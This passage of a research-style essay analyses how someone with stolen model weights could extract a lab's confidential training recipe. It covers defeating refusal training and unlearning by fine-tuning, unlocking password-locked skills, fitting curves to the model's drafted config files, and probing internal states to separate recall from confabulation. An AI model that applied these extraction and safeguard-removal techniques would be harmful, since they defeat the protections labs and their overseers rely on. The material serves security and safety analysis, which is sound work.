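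| Parity | Whether each of eight variables is 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of four to six of them is odd or even | 32,000 | Gave the right value a probability of 80% on average |

The locations task is the clearest example of the method. The researchers gave code numbers to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and trained the model only on their distances and directions to cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They randomly shifted each distance by up to 200 kilometres and rounded it so that the model could not match a figure it had seen in pretraining. After one pass through the data, the model could identify the country a coded city was in. It also gave the correct local food a probability of 57%, on a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

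A model might sometimes guess "Paris" or "x + 14" regardless of its training, so Treutlein and colleagues usually compared each score with a baseline, which was how often the model gave the same answer when asked about a different coded name. For function definitions the baseline was 3%. Given a choice of five descriptions in words, the model picked the right one 74% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. It could also work backwards from an output to an input (60% against 11%), although its training data had always shown the input first. The reversal curse seems to matter less for simple arithmetic, perhaps because models learn how to invert functions in pretraining.

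They also tried putting the training documents into the prompt, up to 200 at a time, with no fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 did worse on all five tasks this way, and it learned essentially nothing on locations, coins and parity. They take this as evidence that the model draws the conclusion during fine-tuning, rather than by recalling a few examples when asked. The comparison favored fine-tuning, because they had chosen the tasks to show its effect. A current model that could write out its reasoning would presumably do much better with the documents in its prompt.

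### Where the models failed

The failures are at least as useful as the successes for judging what a thief would get. GPT-3.5 wrote the correct definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so it had learned that the function adds a small number but could not state which one. Treutlein and colleagues don't know why the results for these two functions differed so much. They suggest noise, the random names they gave the functions, or the influence of the other functions in training. The model could define x + 883, so large constants were not an obstacle in themselves. Functions with two constants, such as 3x + 2, were harder.

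Every model preferred 0.8 when asked whether a biased coin landed on its favoured side with probability 0.7 or 0.8. Models trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly, and the researchers correctly classified 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models by comparing the strength of this preference. The weights therefore held information about the bias, but a person who asked a single model would have got the same answer whichever bias it had trained on. The models also exaggerated the bias when predicting single flips, giving the favoured side a probability of about 0.82 when the true value was 0.7 and about 0.97 when it was 0.8.

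Familiar answers also replaced correct ones in the locations task. In a trial with Ankara as the hidden city, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The model could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing it from a small French town. *Connecting the Dots* therefore used famous cities in the main experiment, so the 56% result applies to hidden facts that the model was already inclined to guess.

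### Between describing and doing

Other experiments test how well a model can act on what its training documents describe. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that always answers in German. They then gave the model an English question addressed to Pangolin and checked whether it answered in German. When the training data repeated one description 300 times, GPT-3 scored at most 6% across the seven tasks, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, it reached 17%. Even the smallest models could learn to repeat the descriptions, so acting on them was harder.

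In another experiment, models were trained on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented news sources, along with some descriptions that named no source. When 75% of the unattributed descriptions agreed with one source, the model followed that source for 92% of the chatbots. A lab's documents often conflict, for example when an old wiki page gives a setting that the lab has since changed. A model could apparently learn which kind of document to follow from how often each kind agrees with the rest.

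In another experiment, training on descriptions changed what a model learned in reinforcement learning. The scoring program gave up to 1 point for a positive film review and 10 points for answering in German, which the prompt did not mention. A small model trained on descriptions of Pangolin was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, while a version trained on the same data without those descriptions never learned to do so. A lab's memos about its reward design could similarly shape the habits its research model learns later, even if the model no longer repeats their text.

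Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can describe their own learned behaviour, as the thief needs the stolen model to do. After fine-tuning changed how much importance models gave to different attributes when making choices, the models could report those amounts accurately as numbers. Further training in explaining their choices made the reports more accurate, even for decisions the fine-tuning had not covered. This is the closest published result to a model stating a numerical rule. A thief who holds the weights could try something similar by generating configuration files that follow made-up rules, training the stolen model to use and state those rules, and then asking it about the lab's own. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the extra training might damage what the model had learned from the real files.

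### Two facts from two documents

Much of what a lab knows depends on combining two documents. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They wrote each question and answer in 30 ways. For most of the pairs, they also trained the models on the combined question, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They then tested the models on combined questions about the remaining pairs, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

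The models had learned every separate fact. They usually answered correctly when they could write out the intermediate person, Hay, but did no better than chance when they could not. Storing the two kinds of fact in the right order in the layers of Llama 3 8B did not help, and neither did training it to represent the intermediate person internally. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model learns "Hay" in one form as an answer and in another as the subject of a question, and that it cannot convert one form into the other without writing the name down.

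The same model could sometimes combine two facts when both had appeared in one training document, or when one came from pretraining. For example, after Llama 3 8B learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language without writing out the intermediate step. Across 17 sets of facts like this, it answered correctly about 20% of the time, although it recalled the invented facts almost perfectly and about 65% of the real ones.

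These limits may be loosening. Evans describes a series of 2025 posts by Ryan Greenblatt as a notable update on earlier work. According to the title of one, recent models can combine two or even three facts without written reasoning. This makes little difference to a thief, who can let the stolen model write out as many steps as it needs.

Experiment records can also link documents through comparisons, as when one note says that method A beat method B and another says that B beat C. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues study this structure in the abstract in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They train models on statements such as a < b and b < c, then test them on whether a < c. Performance changes with the complexity of the task. Working out a lab's ranking of two hundred failed approaches would take many such steps, and would be harder because "beat" may not mean the same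 thing in every experiment.

### The learning-rate rule in three hundred files

Suppose the example lab sets its learning rate η from the width of the network, w, like this:

η = 0.0004 × (1,024 / w)^0.7

Suppose also that the best-known public rule uses an exponent of 0.5 (a square root) instead of 0.7. Both rules are invented for this example. They agree for small models and diverge as the models grow.

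| Width | Learning rate by the lab's rule | Learning rate by the public rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.000400 | 0.000400 |
| 2,048 | 0.000246 | 0.000283 |
| 4,096 | 0.000152 | 0.000200 |
| 8,192 | 0.000093 | 0.000141 |
| 16,384 | 0.000057 | 0.000100 |

For the largest model, the public rule gives a learning rate 1.7 times as high as the lab's, which could make an expensive run unstable. The exponent is the only secret part of the lab's rule, since researchers already know that wider models may need lower rates.

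The files contain plenty of information about the exponent. If engineers typically depart from the rule by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction, and the lab has 300 files spread evenly over the five widths, a simple line fit would give the exponent to within about 0.04. Thirty files would give it to within about 0.13, which is still enough to rule out 0.5. The coin data were also sufficient. A statistician needs 122 flips to tell a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence, and the models saw over ten times as many but couldn't state which bias a coin had. It is uncertain how much of the information in such data a model can put into words.

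Three hundred examples is about a fifth of what each coin had in the experiments and a seventeenth of what each city had. But Treutlein and colleagues did not look for the smallest number that would work, and a lab with several years of experiments may have tens of thousands of files. The small share of training that concerns the rule may be more of a problem. In the experiments, every training example was about one of the hidden facts, and only errors on the answers counted. In a configuration file, the learning rate may take up five tokens out of two thousand, so three hundred files would contain 1,500 such tokens in a corpus that may have a billion.

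The order of entries in a file affects what a language model learns from it. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a file that lists "hidden_size" above "learning_rate" trains it to predict the learning rate from the hidden size, and the reverse order trains it to do the opposite. The results on inverting functions suggest that a model may still be able to predict in the direction it wasn't trained on, but those functions were simple.

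The lab's rule is a harder function than x + 5, with a starting value and an exponent. GPT-3.5's mistakes with x + 5 suggest that a model might get only part of the rule right. It would correctly output that the learning rate falls as the width grows, which a thief would already know, but give the wrong exponent, such as 0.6 or 0.8.

Noise would probably matter less. The models coped with distances that were off by up to 200 kilometres. Their tendency to overstate the probability of a coin's more likely side might even help a thief, who wants the lab's typical learning rate and has little need to know how much it varied.

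The public rule is the most serious obstacle to a model stating its lab's own rule, because it will have appeared far more often in the pretraining data, in papers, tutorials and code. If the two rules were the same, the model would probably state the rule correctly, but the thief would gain nothing. The more the lab's rule differs from public knowledge, the more valuable it is and the more strongly the model will be biased toward familiar answers.

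If a thief asked the stolen model how the lab's learning rate depends on width, the most likely answer would therefore be the square root, an exponent of 0.5. The thief could do better by giving the model several exponents to choose from and checking the probability it assigns to each, as the researchers did with the coins. The researchers could tell 0.7 from 0.8 because they had other models for comparison. The thief could compare against a similar model without the lab's training, or against the original base model if that was stolen too. If the stolen model gave 0.7 a probability of 20% and the comparison model gave it 4%, that would be a clue that the lab uses 0.7, even if both models gave 0.5 the highest probability.

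### From invented functions to a real recipe

Treutlein and colleagues judged in 2024 that models were unlikely to show this ability where it would matter for safety, because those cases call for much more complex reasoning than the tasks they tested. Applying the results to a research recipe requires several assumptions, some weaker than others.

One assumption is that each training example correctly follows the rule. This held in the experiments, apart from deliberate noise, but labs often run sweeps, in which they train the same small model at several learning rates to find the best one. In a sweep of five, four of the configuration files record a rate that wasn't the best. To learn what works, the model would have to connect the setting at the top of a log with the result at the bottom, and many configuration files are stored without their results. However, engineers usually centre a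 sweep on the value they expect to work best, so the files would still reveal the lab's habits. A thief might therefore learn what the lab expected to work without learning what its experiments found.

The hidden facts in most of the experiments also had a name, such as "City 50337", to which the model could attach what it learned. In the mixture task, which had no such names, the models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but did poorly at picking out the two functions behind them. A relation between two lines of a configuration file has no name either, but the lab's files always use the same words for the width and the learning rate. This gives the model more to attach the relation to than the bare numbers of the mixture task.

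A deeper difference is that the models in these experiments only had to recognise something they already knew. Paris, adding 14 and biased coins all appear in pretraining data. Berglund and colleagues mention the same limitation, since GPT-3 already knew how to answer in German, and they expect new tasks to be harder. The learning-rate rule is on the easier side, because a power law is familiar even when its exponent is unusual. If the pattern in a lab's files came from a mechanism that nobody outside had thought of, a model would have to form the idea as well as fit it to the data, which none of these experiments tested.

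It is also uncertain whether these results carry over to today's models, though here the evidence favours the thief. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested. On coins, mixtures and parity it was no better at the training task itself, so the gain seems to come from reasoning about what it had learned. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was better than the 70-billion-parameter version at stating the parity variables but worse at some of the tasks that used them. There appears to be no published test of inductive out-of-context reasoning on the much larger models of 2026, or on a rule from science or engineering. A frontier developer could run such a test cheaply, using the invented rule above and a few thousand generated files.

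Finally, the researchers questioned their models right after fine-tuning. A lab's model would normally be trained further after seeing the configuration files, and further training made the code models in the previous section lose more than half of their verbatim recall of older code. A rule might last longer than a passage of text because the model uses it whenever it writes a configuration file, but this is a guess.

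Reward design may be easier for a thief to recover from a stolen model than the learning-rate rule, since a lab may keep thousands of scored attempts at coding tasks, each showing what earned credit in one case. The data-mixture proportions are probably harder to recover. A model could infer them from a record of which files went into a training run, but they are a dozen numbers that change over time. Failed approaches show up most clearly in what people stopped doing, and none of the experiments tested whether a model could notice that something was missing.

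### Stating the rule and following it

Two of the experiments show that a model may be able to follow a rule but not state it, or the reverse. In the mixture task, models followed a pattern they could seldom describe. Berglund and colleagues' models could repeat the descriptions of the seven chatbots but, on average across them, usually failed to act on the descriptions. The example lab's model could therefore write a learning rate close to 0.000152 into every configuration file for a network of width 4,096 and still give the square-root rule when asked.

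This gap gives the lab little protection for a numerical rule, because the thief can have the model draft a configuration file for each of the five widths and fit a curve to the results. If the drafts follow the lab's rule, the fitted exponent will be close to 0.7, and the thief will have the rule even if the model never worked it out in words. The drafts may not reflect the lab's practice, though.

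A rule that the model can state would still be more useful, particularly for sizes the lab has not yet tried. In the locations task, the models predicted distances well for cities more than 2,000 kilometres away, like those in training, but did worse for closer ones. A model that has only learned to imitate the lab's files could fail in the same way when a thief asks for settings for a network twice as wide as any the lab has trained. With the formula, the thief could calculate the setting directly. The lab's rule gives about 0.000035 at a width of 32,768.

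Non-numerical rules are harder to recover from a model's behaviour. For example, if the lab's engineers always remove one kind of web page from the training data because it makes models repeat themselves, the stolen model might leave those pages out of every data pipeline it writes. The thief could copy the filter, but could learn the reason for it only if the model had read an explanation or worked one out from the results.

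## Does training a model to keep secrets protect them after theft?

A lab can try to stop its research model from revealing its research recipe by training the model to refuse questions about unreleased methods. The lab pairs each question with a polite refusal and fine-tunes the model on the pairs until it reliably declines to answer. The weights still hold whatever the model learned from the lab's documents, and this trained-in confidentiality affects only whether the model writes it down.

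When a lab restricts a document to ten people, access control software on its servers checks each request and sends the file to no one else. Output filters, which check a model's answer before the user sees it, also run on the lab's servers. A thief who copies only the weights gets none of this software. The model's tendency to refuse does come with the weights, but training created it, and the thief can train the weights further to try to remove it.

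Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition that makes the difference precise. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether a lab's warm-up lasts 3,000 or 4,000 steps. Call the answer Y, the trained weights θ, and the weights after some protective treatment U(θ). The treatment has removed the information only if

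I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. In other words, the treated weights must not differ in any predictable way between a lab that uses 3,000 steps and one that uses 4,000. Refusal training can make both labs' models give the same refusal, but it does nothing to make their weights alike.

### What chat training hid

Early chat models seemed to have memorised very little. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 million tokens of GPT-3.5 output with nine terabytes of web text. It found that 0.02% of the tokens belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the web. The comparable figure for a related model without the conversational training was at least 0.85%, about 40 times as much.

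They then fine-tuned chat models on 1,000 texts and measured copying again, excluding any text that appeared in the fine-tuning data. The table shows the share of output tokens that belonged to copied passages.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on ordinary documents | After fine-tuning on text GPT-3.5 had leaked earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% |
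| Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion parameters | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

The fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. The recovery can be incomplete. A Llama 2 model without chat training produced memorised text at a rate of 4.11%, almost three times the rate of the fine-tuned chat model. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the chat model still held memorised text that their method did not reach.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, but newer ones behave similarly. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books. They gave each model a plot summary of a passage, asked for the full text, and measured the share of the book's words that appeared in exact matches of at least five words across 100 attempts per passage. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of a book on average, and never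 more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning only on novels by Haruki Murakami, the models reproduced an average of about 49% of books by other authors, and more than 80% of some.

Llama 3.1 405B provides the clearest evidence that post-training hid the text without erasing it, because Meta released the model's weights from both before and after post-training. The base model reproduced up to 92% of a book. Post-training cut this to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

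These percentages are less dramatic than they look, because 77% of the matched words in books by other authors came from matches of only five to nine words. The output did include long passages from some books. For example, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

A lab's memos differ from these books in two ways that favour the lab. The books are famous, and models reproduced more of the popular ones (a rank correlation of 0.70 with the number of reader ratings). Liu and colleagues also wrote their prompts from the books, whereas a thief has no memos to summarise. However, a thief may not need an accurate description, because asking about one project might produce text about another. Of GPT-4o's copied runs longer than 20 words, 40% came from a different passage than the one requested, and one passage of *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different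 summaries.

The choice of fine-tuning text also mattered. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as Murakami's, but machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning text has to resemble what the model saw in pretraining. Nobody seems to have tested whether public research papers and code would have the same effect on a model that had learned a lab's private papers and code.

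### Skills behind a password

A lab's own staff can't use a research assistant that refuses everyone, so the lab could train it to answer fully when the lab's harness adds a secret marker to the prompt, and to behave like an ordinary model otherwise. A thief without the harness would not have the marker.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built similar models to study hidden abilities. Each model worked at full strength when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. They locked models of about 7 billion parameters on coding, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and multiple-choice exam questions, then tried to recover the hidden abilities by fine-tuning without the password.

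On tasks with long answers, training on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden ability. The exam questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model little to learn from. Training on one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. When the team had no good solutions to train on but could score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

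A thief could probably remove a lock on a research model's skills quickly, by training the model on good solutions to coding problems or on test results from its own attempts. Facts about the recipe are harder to unlock this way, because the thief has no correct answers to train on and no way to score guesses.

Greenblatt and colleagues note that their locks may be easier to undo than naturally hidden abilities. In a small experiment with 18-million-parameter models, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning, but all of them unlocked. The team also did not try to make the locks resist fine-tuning, which a lab protecting its recipe might do.

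### Trained denial

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* tests facts instead of skills. Its three families of models are the one that knew the user's gender, one that gives hints about a secret word without saying it, and one that follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. A smaller model acted as auditor and had to guess the secret, with help from various techniques.

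The best techniques let the auditor find the gender and the encoded instruction over 90% of the time, but nearly all of them failed on the secret word. The encoded instruction is in the prompt, so someone who stole the weights would not have it. The gender and the secret word are both in the weights, but the gender has only two possible answers, while the secret could have been any word. The researchers note that results for the word improved considerably when they combined techniques, for example by also asking for it in another language.

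This is the best evidence that training a model to deny a fact can give that fact some protection, even against someone who can do more than chat with the model. But the auditors had one guess at the word, worked from a single exchange, and did not fine-tune the models. A thief could spend months on many guesses and exchanges, and could fine-tune the model. On the other hand, the auditors knew what kind of secret to look for, and the secrets came from one short round of fine-tuning. The researchers expect knowledge acquired over long, complicated training to be more spread out in the model, and so harder to find.

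Training a model to hide something can also leave a trace. In an earlier draft of the same work, techniques that read the model's internal state seemed much more effective than they were, because the training data was almost entirely about the secret. Mixing in ten times as much ordinary conversation removed most of this inflated effectiveness. A lab that trains refusals on a small, narrow set of questions might similarly make it easier for a thief to see which subjects the lab considers sensitive.

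### When later training makes a model forget

Models can also lose access to what they learned without any refusal training, as StarCoder2 did with older code after fine-tuning on Java. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, tested whether such losses are permanent. They taught six small models, of 0.1 to 4 billion parameters, to link people's names with their email addresses, using the published emails of the energy company Enron. They reduced the models' recall by training them on unrelated text, then briefly fine-tuned each model on 50 of its own guesses, without giving it any true addresses.

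Recall of 100 test addresses rose by 6 to 21 points. In the best case, GPT-2 Medium went from 42 correct addresses to 63. A copy of the model that had never seen the 100 addresses gave 13 correct answers both before and after the same update, presumably because many addresses can be guessed from the person's name. So the gain depended on what the model had learned earlier. Some of the private code that a model seems to lose during later training might then also be recoverable.

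The method worked much worse when Li and colleagues replaced the real pairs with random ones. That matters for a recipe because a model couldn't reconstruct a number such as the 0.7 in the example lab's learning-rate rule from its name. The thief would also need to know the form of the answer, as Li and colleagues did.

### Removing knowledge instead of hiding it

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model while preserving the rest. Deeb and Roger tested three methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, adjusting each so that the model's other knowledge declined by no more than 5%. They chose facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. After unlearning all of them, they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Accuracy on those 157 returned to at least 88% of its original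 level, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts. (Both accuracies include lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, which makes the recovery look somewhat more complete than it was.)

A thief would find this hard to repeat, because it requires hundreds of true facts of the kind the lab tried to remove. The thief could get facts about the lab from published papers, but the lab would have had no reason to make the model unlearn those. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on problems from outside the locked domains was not very effective at opening a lock.

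Deeb and Roger also tested invented birthdays that they had first taught the model by fine-tuning. They warn that unlearning may look more robust on such facts than on facts from pretraining. That would mislead researchers testing whether unlearning can remove dangerous knowledge from an ordinary model, but the same effect would help a lab whose private documents entered the model through fine-tuning. A company that added its internal data before pretraining had finished, as Google did, might benefit less.

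The results in *Sleeping Secrets* are consistent with this. After Li and colleagues applied an established unlearning method to the email addresses, their attack recovered almost nothing extra. Recall went from 71.0% to 71.3% with a moderate setting and stayed at 32.0% with a stronger one. But the moderate setting left most of the addresses available without any attack, so the attack had little left to recover. Their attack was also weaker than Deeb and Roger's, because it used the model's own guesses instead of true facts.

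The surest way to keep a fact out of the weights is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text relevant to biological weapons out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods. Filtering caused no visible loss of other abilities, but the models could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

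O'Brien and colleagues treat that last result as a weakness, but a lab that supplies its confidential documents through retrieval would want this behaviour. The lab also has an advantage because a thief has no copy of its memos to train on, whereas anyone can find biology texts and use them to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

### How well the protection holds up

The argument that confidentiality training adds little after a theft rests on three claims:

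1. The information is still in the weights.
2. The thief can question and train the copy for as long as they like, without the lab noticing.
3. Further training undoes the habit of secrecy at low cost.

The first claim depends on whether the model retained the information at all, which is often doubtful for a fact that appears in one memo. The second is true of any stolen weights, if the thief has enough chips. The evidence for the third is strong for famous text and for skills, but much weaker for an isolated private fact, the kind of secret that matters most here. No published study appears to have taught a model a realistic recipe, trained it to keep the recipe secret, and then measured how much someone with the weights could recover.

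Confidentiality training may still give some protection against people who can only send the model questions. Chat training reduced copying of training text in GPT-3.5 by a factor of about 40, but Nasr and colleagues still recovered more than 10,000 training passages from it for about $200, using only questions. OpenAI has since blocked that attack, which did not work on GPT-4. An outsider who can pay for fine-tuning is in a much stronger position, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through the companies' own services. Tishler (2026), in *Verbatim Recall In LLMs*, a law firm's commentary on that work, suggests that a company fine-tuning a commercial model could unintentionally cause the model to output another company's confidential information.

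Few outsiders can query an internal research model, so this benefit mostly concerns employees who lack clearance for some of the material. Refusals may be a useful second barrier against them, but a lab could also keep the secret out of the weights and supply it only in the prompts of cleared staff. The secret could still leak to people who see the model's output. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word in the prompt, told them not to reveal it, and had them write stories. The word never appeared, but a second model could often tell which of two stories went with a given word, with up to 79% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. Short jokes revealed nothing about the word. When told to avoid anything associated with the word, most models wrote so conspicuously about other things that the avoidance was itself a clue.

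Confidentiality training adds little to the computing a thief needs, but it makes the thief less certain that what the model reveals is true. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take half a million tokens, one forty-millionth of a pretraining run of 20 trillion. A thief who can run a stolen frontier model could do this many times over. The uncertainty arises because a model under pressure to reveal something may also invent it, and the next section covers how a thief might tell the difference. The training may also damage some of the knowledge it hides, though the Llama results cannot show whether the missing text was gone or just harder to reach.

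Tamper-resistance methods aim to train a model so that its safeguards survive later fine-tuning, rather than only take more effort to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) reported safeguards that held through hundreds of steps of further training. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes to the attacker's training set-up could defeat two such methods, including that one. Results like these cover only the attacks the researchers tried, while a thief can keep trying new ones on a stolen copy whose defences the lab cannot update. The methods also mostly aim to stop a model from relearning dangerous knowledge that is available elsewhere. A lab only needs to stop a thief from recovering facts that the thief cannot look up, which may be easier, but researchers have not tested the methods for this purpose.

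Leaving secrets out of training is more dependable than training a model to keep them, but a lab has to consider every file that contains them. The example lab could easily exclude the memo that states its learning-rate rule. It would also have to remove or alter the configuration files that follow the rule, and a model trained on altered files would give the lab's engineers worse settings. The list of two hundred failed approaches is easier to exclude, though the lab would also have to exclude reports on the individual experiments. The model would then keep suggesting ideas the lab had already tried, unless the harness supplied the list whenever an engineer asked for new experiments.

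## How can a recalled recipe be told from an invented one?

A thief who gets past a research model's refusals will receive many confident answers about the lab's methods, and some will be confabulations. These are fluent, plausible answers that don't come from anything the model learned as fact. They read just like real memories, and the thief has no copy of the lab's documents to check them against.

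### Why a research model is likely to invent answers

A model can draw on public papers to give plausible answers to most questions about training. If a thief asks why the example lab's run 41 diverged, the model may answer that the warm-up was too short, because that is a common cause. The lab's memo gave the same reason, but a model that was never trained on the memo could have given it too. The question also reveals that run 41 existed and diverged. If the thief asks for three reasons why the lab dropped an idea, the model will probably give three, even if the lab's notes contain only one.

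In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers attribute such errors to both stages of training.

Some facts that a model learns in pretraining, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model should invent answers about such facts at a rate at least equal to the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Many of the lab's reasons for dropping failed approaches would be facts of this kind, each recorded in a single note. The result covers base models, so it may not hold exactly for a model fine-tuned for several passes on the same note.

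Post-training often makes guessing worse because of how developers grade models. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), several of the most cited tests, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

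If a thief fine-tunes a stolen model to answer questions it used to refuse, the training could also lead it to make up answers when it has none, since refusing and admitting ignorance are similar behaviors. Nobody seems to have measured this for a model with real secrets.

### Agreement across repeated answers

The birthday example suggests an obvious check, which is to ask the same question several times. A model that has learned a fact should keep giving it, and one that is guessing should vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. They sampled ten answers to each question and used a second language model to group the answers that meant the same thing. If a share p of the answers falls into each group, the semantic entropy is

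SE = −Σ p ln p

Suppose the thief asks the model ten times how many warm-up steps the lab uses. If all ten answers say 4,000, the entropy is 0. If seven say 4,000, two say 2,000 and one says 1,000, the entropy is about 0.80. Ten different answers give 2.30, the maximum. Grouping by meaning matters because a measure based on exact wording would count "4,000 steps" and "a warm-up of four thousand steps" as disagreement.

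Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, covering subjects such as trivia, life sciences and school mathematics, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each method by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording.

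The method also works on longer text, which matters to a thief who asks the stolen model for a page about the lab's training methods. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and broke them into 150 claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, asked GPT-4 those questions afresh, and measured how well the answers agreed. This again told true claims from false ones better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

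A thief should ask each question in a new session. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that once a model has invented one claim in a long answer, it states later invented claims more consistently. These later inventions had 28–34% lower semantic entropy than the first ones and were nearly four times as common. A plausible reason is that the model writes later text to fit its first invention. The tests used models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

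### When the model is consistently wrong

Checking whether a model's answers agree can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, and *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) and the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) make the same point about consistency checks in general.

The stolen model would make several errors of this kind about the example lab's recipe. It might give the public square-root rule ten times out of ten when asked how the learning rate depends on width. It might also consistently give the data mixture that the lab used for two years and has just replaced, and both answers would pass the check.

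Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested how much this matters for current methods. They asked each question in up to 30 wordings, with several instructions and settings, and sorted the wrong answers into three types. In some cases at least one version of the question brought out the right answer. In others, the model never got it right but admitted uncertainty at least once. In the rest, it was wrong and confident every time. (Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for this last type, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that vary from one attempt to the next.)

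In a re-test of 14 recent detection methods on two models, the methods were better at flagging admitted uncertainty than confident errors. They had the most trouble with errors that persisted through every rewording. On those errors, signals from inside the network worked better than signals from the output.

About ten wordings of each question were enough to sort most questions reliably, but only with the correct answers in hand. A thief who rewords a question and gets two different answers learns that the model is unreliable on that point, but still has to choose between them.

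Comparing the stolen model with a public model that had no access to the lab's files would help expose some consistent errors. If both give the square-root rule, the thief learns almost nothing about the lab from the stolen model's answer. The comparison would not expose the outdated data mixture, because only the stolen model could give it.

### The model's own confidence

A thief can ask the model how sure it is. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested this with probabilities and with scores on several scales, and it performed poorly on factual questions. A better version shows the model a proposed answer and measures the probability it gives to the word "True". In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, this scored 0.698, well below semantic entropy, although it seemed to improve as models got larger. Their prompts also included up to 20 examples with known answers, which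 a thief would have to take from public facts.

### Signals inside the network

Someone with the weights can also read the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues tested whether these numbers hold more information than the output does. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse is or which company made a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to judge from the model's internal state whether a proposed answer was correct.

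The study paired correct answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best measure based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma 2 and 14% for Llama 3, so a thief could not predict how much a probe would add.

One test question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, but the probe ranked the correct answers above all the wrong ones. A model could similarly favor a better-known public method over its lab's private one.

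But the practical gain was small. Always taking the model's most likely next word gave the correct answer 21.2% of the time, taking the most common of the 1,000 answers gave 22.0%, and taking the one the probe rated highest gave 23.7%. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, so no method of choosing among them could have helped. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. A thief with a list of plausible techniques could therefore use the probe to rank them.

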